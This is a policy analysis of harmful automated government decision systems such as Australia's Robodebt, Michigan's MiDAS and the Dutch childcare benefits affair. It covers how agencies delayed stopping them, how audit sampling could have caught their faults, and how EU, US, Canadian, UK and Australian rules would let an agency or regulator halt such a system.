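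In an average month, Robodebt wronged more people than NAV is known to have wronged in 25 years. Australia's population is about five times Norway's, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

The number of people harmed can depend more on how many people a rule covers than on the technology used. In Ireland, the boards routinely charged residents without automation, so the error reached almost everyone the rule covered. They wronged more people per month than the Dutch tax authority did with a risk score.

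The best comparison is therefore within a single agency. In late 2016 Robodebt sent as many notifications in a week as the number of files Australian compliance officers had once reviewed in a year, so the department was processing the same kind of mismatch about 50 times as fast. The number of wrong debts did not necessarily rise as steeply, but by January 2017 nearly 100,000 people had debts based on averaging.

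That speed may even have shortened the delay. Norway had about two dozen new victims a month, spread across the country, and each could believe that the mistake was their own. Robodebt's online system went into general use in September 2016, and by December it had harmed enough people for their cases to be widely reported in newspapers. On this evidence, automation mainly increases the number of people harmed while an agency delays, with little sign that it lengthens the delay.

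## Why warnings inside agencies failed, and what an internal stop needs

Much of the delay in these cases came after someone had told the agency what was wrong. Outsiders had not seen these warnings, so they could do little about them. Some officials had seen them, but the ones who wanted to stop the system mostly lacked the authority, and the officials who could have stopped it had reasons to keep it running.

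### Five ways to lose a warning

| What went wrong | Example | Power that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency settled appeals one by one | Robodebt | Someone counts the reversals and must act on them |
| Legal advice stayed in a drawer | Robodebt | Advice goes to a person who can halt the system |
| The budget already included the savings | Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits | The decider does not answer for the savings |
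| No substitute was ready | Arkansas care hours | The agency tests a fallback process beforehand |
| Outsiders could only recommend | Dutch childcare benefits | The agency must suspend the system or publish its reasons |

The official who counts lost appeals has to record the reason for each. Forty losses in a quarter may result from forty separate clerical errors, but if the agency lost them all because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, one fault affects everyone. The count should include cases the agency concedes before a hearing. Otherwise managers can keep the number low by conceding, as Human Services did with Masterton's robodebt. A high count doesn't measure the error rate, but it is a good reason to check a random sample of files.

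Social Services never asked Clayton Utz to finalise its draft opinion on Robodebt. A useful rule would treat any draft legal advice as final after, say, 30 days and send it to a named official who can halt the system. Even this rule might not have stopped Robodebt, since both responsible ministers saw the first legal warning and the scheme went ahead.

An official who would have to find the savings elsewhere if a system were paused will tend to read doubtful advice in the system's favor. The power to pause should therefore belong to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system and who did not approve it. The second condition would have mattered at the Post Office, which had years of convictions to defend. An official with no stake in a system usually knows less about it than its managers do, so she needs the right to see files and question staff without the managers' permission.

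A fallback process that has never been tried may fail when it is needed. An agency could test it by having staff decide a few hundred cases by hand each year, which would also show how often they disagree with the software. The manual process does not need to handle as many cases as the software. If Human Services had returned to its earlier manual reviews, it would have recovered genuine overpayments more slowly, but the delay would have harmed few people.

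A duty to suspend a system or publish reasons for refusing would leave the decision with the agency. Dutch ministers would probably have refused to suspend the childcare rule after the ombudsman's report of August 2017, because they believed the CAF 11 case was an isolated failure. But they would have had to defend that belief in public, and MPs could have asked for evidence two years before the rule ended.

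### What fifty files would have shown

In the worst systems, finding the fault would have been cheap. Michigan reversed 93 per cent of the first large batch of computer-made fraud findings that it reviewed. Suppose an independent examiner had drawn 50 such findings at random. If p is the share that are wrong and n the number of files, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/50) ≈ 0.07

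so the estimate would normally fall within about 7 percentage points of the truth. For all the computer-only findings, of which Michigan reversed 85 per cent, the margin is about 10 points. Nobody needs a more exact figure to see that such a system should not be accusing people of fraud.

The agency's software made about 1,800 of these findings a month, so the sample would have been less than 3 per cent of one month's findings. Five examiners could have finished the sample in a month, even if each file took two working days.

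A sample this small can also support a simple rule, such as pausing the system if 10 or more of the 50 findings are wrong.

| True share of wrong findings | Chance that the rule triggers a pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 96% |
| 85% | Practically 100% |

The rule would almost never pause a system with a 5 per cent error rate and would almost always pause one like Michigan's. Systems with error rates between these two would need a larger sample.

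Random checks are much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including a wrong one. The agency would have to check about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A check of 50 branch accounts could easily have missed Horizon's duplicate cash deliveries. To find a fault like that, an agency has to investigate complaints and keep a log of known errors that other people can read.

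The arithmetic also holds only if the examiner recognises a wrong finding, and Michigan's own staff often did not. An examiner who only asked whether MiDAS had followed its own rules might have passed most of the files. To catch the errors, she would have had to compare each finding with the law and ask the employer and the claimant what had happened.

### A stop in the third month

Michigan's agency wrongly accused an estimated 32,000 to 35,000 people over the 22 months in which it issued automatic findings. If it accused them at an even rate, stopping the automatic findings after three months would have spared about 86% of them.

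| Assumption | People spared |
|---|---|
| Even rate, and all wrong accusations end | 28,000 to 30,000 |
| Even rate, but only the automatic findings end | 21,000 to 23,000 |
| Half of all accusations come in the first three months, and the rest end | 16,000 to 17,500 |

The second row adjusts for the fact that the computer alone made about 77 per cent of the reversed findings. The third adjusts for timing, because the agency was also searching old claims and may have made more accusations early on. All three rows assume that the fallback process would have made no new mistakes and that the agency would have acted as soon as it had the result. They count people, so they leave out the money and distress that people already accused would have been spared if the agency had stopped pursuing them.

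Robodebt's pilot was small, so a stop three months into it would have spared nearly everyone. A stricter test counts from September 2016, when the online version went into general use. Nearly five months later, 99,404 of the roughly 433,000 eventual victims had debts from the online version. A stop then would still have spared somewhat fewer than 334,000 people, since some of the 433,000 already had debts from the earlier manual version.

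### Pilots that agencies ended themselves

In October 2015 the police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg began testing Precobs, a commercial program that predicts where burglars are likely to strike again soon after a break-in. It scored places, so it was not strictly an automated decision system about people. The police commissioned an outside evaluation from the Max Planck Institute. Gerstner and Dohse (2023) report in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* that the first evaluation gave no clear result. Partly for that reason, the police stopped using the program when its licence ran out at the end of 2016.

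They then ran a second trial with a better design. For part of it, in 2017 and 2018, the police sent local officers a random selection of alarms and withheld the rest. After allowing for other factors, each alarm that officers received reduced follow-up burglaries in the area by about 0.29 on average. Stuttgart's police spent about 79 hours on each alarm, so if the average effect held there, they spent roughly 270 hours for each burglary prevented. Some burglars may also have gone to the next town instead.

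Redden and colleagues date the end of Precobs in the state to 2019, but it is unclear how much the second evaluation contributed. There had also been some outside pressure from the state's data protection commissioner, who announced in *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017) that the program had hardly any positive effect. That was harsher than the researchers' own verdict.

The first stop was easier because the licence was expiring. Anyone who wanted to keep the system had to propose renewing it, and the evaluation had given them little evidence to support their case. Under an open-ended contract, somebody would have had to propose ending the system and win the argument.

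The London borough of Hackney spent £361,400 over four years on a system that was supposed to warn social workers about children at risk. The system combined records on matters such as truancy, domestic abuse and youth offending. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reports that the system alerted the council to seven children it didn't already know about who might benefit from help, which comes to about £51,600 per child. The council said the data were more limited than expected and uneven in quality, and it ended the pilot.

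Reporters and opposition politicians had already been asking questions. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* had revealed that the council would not release details of the system and did not tell families it was using their data. The scrutiny may have hastened the decision, but the poor results would have been reason enough. The alerts ran alongside the council's usual work and triggered no action, so social workers lost nothing they depended on.

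Amsterdam's pilot is better documented, because the city gave reporters its model and test results. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics to choose which ones to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a first trial in which staff re-examined the applications the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data, which removed most of that gap, and then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023.

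According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city judged the pilot on whether the model was unbiased and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The model failed on both counts. It sent more people to investigators, was hardly any better at choosing them, and was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November, although his staff had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city had spent an estimated €535,000 on it.

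The city didn't require proof of bias before stopping the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model did not discriminate. The gap between women and men may have been weak evidence by itself. If half of the nearly 1,600 applications were from women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, the gap would amount to about 98 women and 80 men wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If the rate for men was 30 per cent, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

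Nobody forced Groot Wassink to stop, though he expected criticism if he continued. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had called for an end to the experiment, and in January 2023, reporters had requested the records. The city had also announced in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

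Like Rotterdam's risk score, these systems were easier to stop than Robodebt or Horizon, because the agencies had a replacement and no past wrongs to admit. The evaluations also helped, because they gave each agency evidence that could count against its own system. These cases are a good reason to run pilots with a fixed end date and a written test for success, but they don't show that an agency will act on evidence that a system it has used for years is failing.

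### Australia's automatic cancellations

An Australian case comes closer to such a test. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, people on unemployment benefits collect demerits if they miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs without a valid reason. Those who collect enough can enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure can cost them their whole benefit for four weeks, after which they have to reapply. An official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded none, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

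Until April 2022, the law said that the benefit "must" be cancelled in these circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was right for each person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains why the software kept cancelling benefits as before. Policy staff at the employment department, which was responsible for the framework, thought its lawyers knew that the process was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording required. In April 2021, when officials were drafting the bill, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

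Both agencies assumed that the automation was lawful, so their quality checks could not reveal that it wasn't. Every cancellation skipped the same step, so anyone could have found the fault by comparing a single file with the new law, without sampling 50.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, two months before the advice was final. By then the software had unlawfully cut off 964 people in 27 months, or about 36 a month. At that rate, about 350 of them lost their benefit after the lawyers raised the problem, and about 125 after the draft arrived.

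The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, was unsure whether the department should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but he was sure it should have paused in March 2024. He wrote that by waiting, the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of taking it on itself.

This was still an internal stop by the definition used for the other cases. The department had hired the lawyers, its own head made the decision, and the news reports and campaigners' statements that Anderson cites all appeared after the pause. The stop came less than ten months after the warning, compared with about five years for Robodebt. The royal commission on Robodebt had reported in July 2023, which probably made officials take such advice more seriously. The new wording also helped, because an official who "may" cancel a benefit can also decide not to.

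The department made no public announcement in July and did not brief the Ombudsman until 27 November, although he thought it should have briefed him around the time of the pause. Another 45 people lost their benefits in automated cancellations under a related rule, which the department did not pause until September.

Earlier, the department had tried to repair faults in the framework without pausing it. In April 2020 its technical staff found an error that kept people in the penalty zone too long. They found a second error in 2021, and the department released fixes for both in August and September 2023. The two errors affected 1,165 people in total. The fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties.

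Parliament had also tried to prevent this kind of failure. The 2022 law required the department's head to issue digital protections, including for fairness and transparency, but set no deadline. More than three years later she still had not issued them, because the department was waiting for government-wide rules on automated decisions. A duty to suspend a system or publish reasons could fail in the same way if it had no deadline.

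In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the software and could not vouch for its decisions. By then the employment department (DEWR) had also paused benefit reductions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published that December, examined how the agencies were making amends and how they supervised the private firms that set job seekers' tasks. Later that month, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced that the department would add human decision-makers and fund compensation. Reductions and cancellations would stay paused until the department could show that the process was lawful.

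### What stopping costs

Stopping a system that pays benefits could leave people without money. The agency can usually avoid this by stopping only the step that takes something away. When the employment department did this, people kept receiving their benefits and the department gave up only a penalty. Idaho's court orders similarly kept disabled people on their earlier budgets.

Pausing for a false alarm also costs money, but the amount can be small. At the rates in Anderson's report, four weeks of benefit came to between A$1,430 and A$1,670 for most people. If the department had paused in September 2023 and the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, it would have paid about 350 people less than A$600,000 in total that it could have withheld. This estimate excludes any effect on other people's willingness to meet the requirements.

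The same reasoning shows how sure an official needs to be. Let p be the probability that the cancellations are unlawful. Let k be the harm to a claimant of wrongly losing a dollar, divided by the harm to the government of needlessly paying one. If M dollars are at stake, continuing has an expected cost of p × k × M and pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. Pausing is therefore better when

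p > 1/(1 + k)

If the two harms are equal, the official should pause once the cancellations are more likely than not to be unlawful. If losing a dollar hurts the claimant three times as much, she should pause once the probability that they are unlawful reaches 25 per cent. The benefit was already below the poverty line, so a k well above 1 seems reasonable. The threshold would be even lower for a system such as MiDAS, because an agency that pauses a valid debt can usually collect it later.

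This calculation works less well when the fallback process also makes mistakes. Ending Smart Check meant returning to Amsterdam's caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He had a point, since nobody had tried as hard to correct the caseworkers' bias. But the model had done no better than the caseworkers in the live pilot, so the city had little reason to keep using it while trying to reduce bias in both.

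Managers can also win over an internal monitor or ignore a warning, as Dutch tax officials did after Palmen's memo. A stop would depend less on the monitor's courage if licences expired, a bad sample automatically triggered a pause, and the results went to the public auditor and the managers at the same time. Managers could still define a "wrong" decision so narrowly that few files would count, so the auditor would need to recheck some of the 50 files from time to time.

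Finally, some of the harm comes from the policy and would continue even if the software worked perfectly. Someone whose benefit the software cancelled in March 2022 lost four weeks' money, as did someone cut off in May, but only the May cancellation was unlawful. In *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025), the Australian Council of Social Service calls on the government to stop using the whole framework against people on income support. An official with the power to halt unlawful or inaccurate decisions could not do that. She could report how many people the penalties affected and what happened to them, but only Parliament could decide whether anyone should lose a month's income for missing appointments.

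## Laws and rules that let an agency or regulator halt a system

Several governments now have rules that require or allow someone to switch off a faulty decision system. One way to test these rules is to imagine each in force in Australia in late January 2017. By then, nearly 100,000 people had debts calculated from averaged income, and both government lawyers and the main welfare council had warned about the method.

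### Whether a data match counts as AI

The strongest of these rules apply only to artificial intelligence, and Robodebt divided a yearly total by a number of fortnights.

The European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk any software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which was Robodebt's purpose. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that just carry out rules written by people. There is a weak argument that Robodebt would still be covered, because the 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provide for high-risk systems that involve no training on data. However, Robodebt's calculation was a division, which probably doesn't count as inference.

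The American rule is narrower still. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director to federal agencies, lists detecting fraud against government services and deciding penalties in benefit cases among its sensitive uses of AI. But its definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so it covers a learned risk score with five variables but not a rulebook with 5,000 branches.

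Michigan's logic trees, the Dutch student-grant criteria and Horizon's bookkeeping would probably fall outside both definitions. In the Dutch childcare affair, the learned risk score would count as AI, but the all-or-nothing rule, which probably caused most of the financial harm, would not.

Other countries' definitions start from the decision instead of the technology. Canada's guide to its directive includes data matching, even when an officer makes the final decision. British data protection law covers automated processing of personal data of any kind. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a Senate report, treats automated decisions as ranging from fixed formulas to machine learning. All three definitions would cover Robodebt, but the explicit duties to stop a system are in the European and American rules.

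### Europe's duty to suspend

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the provision for "deployers" (organisations that use a system), contains the main European duty to suspend a system. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using a high-risk system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the regulator "without undue delay" and "shall suspend the use of that system". Nobody has to prove harm first, but the provision sets no limit in days, and the agency judges for itself whether it has a reason.

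Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". But deployers can still organise their own staff as they choose, so the overseer could report to a manager who is relying on the system to save money.

If an agency doesn't suspend a dangerous system, a national regulator called a market surveillance authority can investigate. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the regulator can order the operator to correct or withdraw the system, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries have not yet appointed all the authorities they need.

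Two other parts of Article 26 depend less on an agency suspecting a problem with its own system. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Police who use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need approval from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. If necessary, they can get this approval up to 48 hours afterwards. If approval is refused, they must stop "with immediate effect".

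None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start for benefits and most other public services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already in use by the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same final date. A benefits agency that starts using a system in December 2026 and does not significantly change its design has 44 months before the duty applies. By coincidence, this is also the median delay between first harm and stop in the eight cases compared earlier.

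### America's order to discontinue

Vought's memo has the plainest instruction to stop. It gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for every "high-impact" use, meaning any use where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects people. The safeguards include testing before launch, monitoring, human oversight and a route of appeal. Agencies also need an impact assessment, checked by a reviewer who took no part in the development. If a use falls short, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This applies only to the AI function, so an agency can end a harmful use and keep the software, as Michigan did with MiDAS.

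It is easier to show that a safeguard is missing than that a system is risky, because an official can see that there is no appeal process without deciding whether the system is unfair. But the agency does its own checking, and its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

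Someone harmed by a non-compliant system cannot sue under the memo, because it creates no rights for the public. It also binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover the state agencies that ran the systems in Michigan, Idaho, Arkansas and Oregon.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Some agencies halted AI uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes replies from some of the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four or moved them back to a stage before deployment. The State Department's list showed a retired pilot, although a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing.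 The article does not mention anyone harmed by these systems, so it is unclear whether the rule ended any harm.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from their systems. The Department of Energy had applied it to two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but decided in April that they were not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights. But an agency can avoid the duty to stop a system if it is allowed to reclassify that system itself.

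Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had moved 32 of them out of the higher-risk category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and moved eight into it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses in a category presumed high-impact that agencies ruled were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the rules, told FedScoop it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would also cover a system whose output an officer approves without much thought.

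Agencies also documented their compliance poorly. The 2025 inventories listed 445 high-impact uses, and more than 85 per cent of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings. Agencies had begun publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline, and a blank field may mean that the paperwork was missing rather than the safeguard itself. But when FedScoop checked after the deadline, five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had still not published an update.

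FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the Energy Department did not even class that tool as high-impact. The low number is weak evidence of good compliance, because an agency that can relabel a system or leave a form incomplete has little need for a waiver.

### Canada's conditions and Britain's looser rule

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, mainly sets conditions that a federal department must meet before launching a system. Officials have to consult the department's lawyers, complete a questionnaire that rates the system's impact on a four-level scale, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan, similar to a fallback process, for when the system is unavailable. If a department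 breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can use its general authority over departments, but an affected person has to appeal or go to court.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on significant decisions made about people wholly by automated means. Previously, organisations could make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's consent or under specific legal authority. The Act allows them more generally, with stricter limits when they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it and have a human reconsider it on request.

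These protections apply to one person at a time. The processing stops for everyone only if the data protection regulator issues an enforcement notice or a court intervenes. The Act sets no deadline for either.

### Registers

The Netherlands and the UK also publish registers of the algorithms their public bodies use. A register cannot halt a system, but it could shorten the first part of the delay, when no one outside knows the system exists. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) considers a hypothetical flawed system in Australia, and the first problem it lists is how citizens would discover that automation might be at fault.

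So far the registers are mostly empty. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites a 2024 Dutch audit in which only 5 per cent of the AI systems that public bodies reported were in the public register. It calls the British register a small collection of fairly basic information, even though a mandatory recording standard now exists. The British register may be small partly because use of AI is limited. In a 2024 National Audit Office survey, 37 per cent of 87 government bodies said they had deployed AI. Limited use does not explain the Dutch figure, because the auditors knew about the missing systems.

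The European ban on using unregistered systems would give agencies a much stronger reason to complete their entries. But the ban has been postponed, which fits what Mark and Morison see as a general softening of AI rules since 2024.

### Australia after the royal commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two general recommendations about automated decisions, neither of which gives anybody the power to halt a system. It said the government "should consider" a consistent legal framework for these decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. Where agencies do automate, it said, people should have a clear path to review, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules.

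iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. For these two, it agreed only to consider them. Brookes's *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* dates the promise on the legal framework to 2023. By mid-2026, the Attorney-General had the task of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In January 2026, the information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it.

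Agencies have meanwhile continued to automate decisions. In November 2025 the health department mandated a tool that sorts older people into funding classes, using data that a human assessor collects. Assessors could not override results they thought were wrong. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman began investigating complaints. The Senate then passed a bill requiring the tool to support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported on it.

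The aged-care assessment tool stayed in use, but assessors got some relief. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, published in September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney describes a late fix that applies only when a result is "clearly incorrect".

The government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would go further by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, object that the bill has few safeguards for such a sensitive area.

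Two private bills would carry out parts of the royal commission's report. Andrew Wilkie introduced one in August 2025, and Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) records no progress beyond that day's speeches. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) dates her bill to 7 September 2026. Her bill would require agencies to disclose automation, let a person override high-risk decisions and give people a quick right of review. Neither bill is likely to pass without the government's votes. Until such a law exists, stopping a system in Australia depends on the agency itself, the courts or parliament. The employment department, for example, paused benefit cancellations in 2024.

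### Would any of these rules have stopped Robodebt?

| Rule, if in force in January 2017 | Covers Robodebt? | Who would have had to act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | The department or a regulator | No stop |
| US memo | No | The department | No stop |
| Canadian directive | Yes | The department | No stop |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, for wholly automated debts | Each claimant, or the regulator | Individual reviews |
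| Public registers | Yes, if complete | Nobody | No stop |
| Chaney's bill | Yes | Officials reviewing cases | Individual reviews, perhaps more |

Widening the definition of AI would not have been enough to stop the scheme, because the European duty leaves the first judgement to the agency. In January 2017 the Department of Human Services clearly had "reason to consider" that averaging endangered people's rights, but ministers were insisting that nothing was wrong. A regulator would have had to overrule the department. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in early 2017, and after officials misled him he reported that its rules reflected the law. A regulator with the power to order a stop could have made the same mistake.

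The Canadian requirements to consult lawyers and have a human make the decision would not have cured the fault. The lawyers had already given their warning in 2014, and officers in the 2015 pilot raised debts from averaged income by hand.

Individual review, as in the British Act and Chaney's bill, would have helped the people who asked for it. The department could have conceded those cases and still averaged everyone else's income, as it did after losing in the tribunal. Chaney's bill would also have made the method public, but newspapers had largely done that by January 2017.

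Some of the royal commission's lesser-known recommendations might have done more. One would require the budget papers that go to Cabinet to include any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation. In 2015 those papers stated that Robodebt needed no legislation. Under the recommended rule, ministers would have found the lawyers' contrary advice attached. Officials willing to mislead Cabinet could still have left it out, but they would have clearly broken a rule rather than made a drafting choice.

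Another recommendation gives the two departments three months to finalise a draft legal opinion or record why they have not. Under this rule, Social Services would have had to finalise the Clayton Utz draft of August 2018, or explain why it had not, by that November, a year before the scheme stopped. The recommendation does not specify who must act on the opinion, so the department could still have filed a final version and continued the scheme.

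### Bans compared with lawsuits

If agencies are slow to suspend their own systems, legislators could ban the worst ones in advance. The main argument for bans is that lawsuits take a long time. The Dutch coalition waited 22 months for its ruling on SyRI, which had been in use for about three years before that. Disabled people in Idaho sued and then waited more than two years for an order that protected everyone. If a system is banned before it is used, no one has to find victims or pay refunds. Such bans and moratoriums make up 18 of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues collected.

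Those figures make bans look better than they are, though. A city council can easily ban a tool that none of its departments relies on, while lawsuits tend to concern systems that an agency is determined to keep. The survey also doesn't record how long campaigners worked to get each ban passed.

The usual objection to a ban is that it blocks useful systems along with harmful ones. A ban on data matching in welfare would have prevented Robodebt, but it would also have ended the older manual reviews, which started from the same data match. The Veterans Affairs department's high-impact uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and a general ban on AI in public health services would remove them too. Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people.

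Legislators can reduce this drawback by writing the ban narrowly, but a narrow ban is harder to enforce. The EU's 2026 amendments forbid certain systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. To avoid outlawing every image generator, the ban on supplying them covers only systems that are built for that purpose, or that can readily produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulator has to decide which safeguards meet that standard, and suppliers who disagree may challenge the decision in court.

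Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful from the first day, but it took lawsuits to end it, which shows how little a prohibition may achieve without someone to enforce it. An explicit ban on raising debts from averaged income alone would at least have left less room for the 2017 legal opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort".

Santow and Sacher similarly want the law governing the disability scheme to specify which kinds of decision are and aren't safe to automate. Such a law could let software approve a payment but require a person to decide whether to cut one. If the software cut someone's support by itself, a judge could find the breach without examining the formula.
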